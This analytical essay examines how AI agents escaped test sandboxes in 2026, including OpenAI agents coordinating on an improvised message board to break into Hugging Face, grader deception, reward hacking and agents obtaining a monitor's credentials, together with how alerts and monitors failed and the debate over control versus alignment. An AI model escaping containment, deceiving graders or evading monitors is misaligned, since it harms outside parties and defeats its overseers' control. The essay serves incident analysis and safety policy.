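Confirming that tasks have solutions can help keep agents isolated. Anthropic says that agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, which makes them more likely to go beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence can turn out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's own tests, and the model then has to guess what it may do.

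Anthropic has asked its outside testers to commit to these practices, but it would have to inspect some of their sandboxes to know whether the testers follow them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). That was quick, but the break-in had begun ten days earlier, and staff had seen signs of trouble eight weeks before the announcement. This table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

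| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the July security response didn't know how much it mattered |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and removed shared passwords; hacking tests resumed two days later |
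| 19 July | Another alert, about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI had no rule that such an alert stops the test. In May it had no reliable way to get a strange observation to the person who needed it. These are ordinary management failures that could have happened at a hospital or a chemical plant.

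Several other safeguards were absent. OpenAI had switched off its products' filters because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. That is a good reason to remove the filters, but removing them makes the other safeguards more important. OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes while it works, covered most of the company's internal coding but not these tests. Many agents shared one password for an internal service that supplied software, contrary to least privilege, and they used the service to exchange messages when each should have been working alone. The tests also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

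OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it. The agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about, so the failure of isolation is harder to blame on carelessness than the other failures. The agents got out again on 8 July, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what the agents had done, and they may miss a different attack.

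Outsiders examined only part of this. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but says that virtually all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The events in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope, so the investigators couldn't judge why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any omission that was important to its conclusions. Unlike American air crash investigators, METR and Redwood depended on an invitation. METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies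 from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

### Anthropic's open door

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during hacking tests run in an outside company's environment. The models didn't have to break out, because someone had left the internet connection open, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the settings of the test environment, when it needed several. Checking those settings before each test would probably have prevented all three incidents.

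The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before it was disclosed. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. That seems fair, because Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in July, and if each of the three incidents had appeared in just one of them, a random sample of 1 percent would have missed all three 97 percent of the time.

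On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. This time the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the product safeguards were off by design. Anthropic now says that when a test needs the internet, it will work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Running such a test without knowing this seems hard to justify.

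Testing before release didn't help much either. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a badly configured hacking task with no permitted solution.

Meta also said after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That brief account doesn't identify the safeguard that failed. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, but says he got no answer. Until companies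 publish such counts, outsiders can't tell whether the known incidents are most of the total or a small part of it.

### What the companies changed, and what it cost

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI also quarantined the model behind most of the attack and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. When OpenAI trains or tests a model with access to tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are expected to pause the work.

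This rule supplies the consequence that was missing on 27 June, but it could be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 20,000 runs a day, two of which are dangerous, and flags 99 percent of dangerous runs and 1 percent of harmless ones. Staff would get about 200 false alarms a day along with the two real ones. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 100 hours a day, or more than 12 people working full time. Tired people start to assume that alarms are false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had made this assumption about alarms on faulty training tasks, which stayed in use longer as a result.

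Anthropic had begun its largest effort in April, before it knew of any of these incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Anthropic later acknowledged, "What this work missed was evaluations". A company can spend heavily on security and still leave a gap like this one, so it also needs someone whose job is to check evaluations.

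Neither company gave a total cost. OpenAI wrote only of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If an engineer costs $600,000 a year, reassigning 150 engineers for three months costs about $22 million. Delay could cost a lot more. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late loses nearly $400 million. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that rigour is expensive mainly because it takes time, which a company in a race is least willing to give up. Outside scrutiny looks cheap by comparison. METR's investigation used $400,000 worth of computing, and the embedded evaluators whom Amodei has promised to admit would mostly require a company to give up some secrecy.

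Basic safeguards therefore cost money, though Pinker's remarks about brakes and Cuisinarts might suggest otherwise. They are still much cheaper than halting AI development, and a company that stops a test after the first alert may avoid having to pause its training later.

### Bad security or bad goals?

The Breakthrough Journal essay describes the failures as familiar. The agents often used methods that human hackers have used for decades, and repeated behaviour that had earned rewards in training. The essay compares such tests with test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to learn where it breaks. A TechCentral.ie columnist more bluntly calls the attack evidence of the "absolutely appalling information security" found throughout industry, and asks why nobody had physically separated the test machines from the network. The columnist thinks companies neglect security because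 it is difficult, boring and expensive, and adds no value they can note in a spreadsheet.

Much of this is right, and it doesn't depend on the columnist's further claim that AI can't decide anything because it has no mind. But the comparison with test pilots is flawed, because their crashes don't usually damage other people's property.

Others think the agents' conduct matters more than the weak security. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that many had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Some others refused, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". The first reports, published before METR's investigation, had made the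 agents sound almost innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating.

The agents didn't need anything from Hugging Face, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating, so hundreds of them broke into the company, partly to learn how the grading worked. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

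An experiment by Anthropic supports parts of both accounts. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly. So the familiar mistake of rewarding the wrong thing can produce a system that does serious harm to raise its score. The comparison makes Anthropic's products look good. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so real behaviour could differ. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

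The two sides can therefore agree about what happened and still disagree about whether engineers can fix the training faster than models find new ways to cheat. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and OpenAI's agents probed their surroundings more often as a training run went on. This supports the view that isolation only postpones the problem. But the incidents can't show how well a full set of basic safeguards would have worked, because neither company had one in place.

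### Whether control is enough without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expected controlling AI to be a growing part of many people's jobs. The AI Futures Project disputes that control is enough without alignment, and expects models so capable that every calculation about what AI "can't possibly do" becomes irrelevant. This matters for control because anyone designing a sandbox has to assume there is something the model inside it can't do.

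Control and alignment also make each other more effective. Suppose a company runs a model a million times, the model attempts something dangerous in one run in 1,000, and safeguards stop 99 percent of the attempts. Then 10 attempts succeed. That number falls to one if the safeguards let through a tenth as many attempts, or if better alignment makes attempts ten times rarer. With both improvements, the company should expect one success in ten million runs. As models get better at getting past safeguards, the company depends more on alignment. If a more capable model gets past the original safeguards half the time, the number of successes rises from 10 to 500, and the company has to make attempts 50 times rarer to get back to 10.

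OpenAI's results on control are encouraging. Its agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and software that its products use. But this is not clear evidence of control, because an instruction to stay within bounds works only if the model is inclined to follow it, which depends on alignment. OpenAI also uses a separate model to review risky actions before they happen, which is a better test of control. In preliminary experiments, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

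That reviewer is itself an AI system, as are most of the monitors, because people can't do the work alone. METR's investigators had over 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Controlling AI on this scale therefore requires some AI systems that are aligned, meaning that they do what their operators want, even if the systems they monitor are not. Aligning monitors is easier than aligning every powerful model, because a monitor has a narrow job and needs little access, and staff can test it by planting bad behaviour for it to find.

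Monitors also depend on models' written reasoning being informative. OpenAI's agents were very open in theirs, even about deceiving the automatic grader. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on some of its models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. Monitors can also come under attack. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool.

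Basic safeguards would probably have prevented most of the harm in the summer of 2026. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for spending on control, at least while companies leave internet connections open and let tests continue after an alarm. Once companies fix these failures, further spending on control will achieve less. If a model could defeat most of the safeguards, alignment research could easily become the better use of money, but it would have to start before such a model existed.
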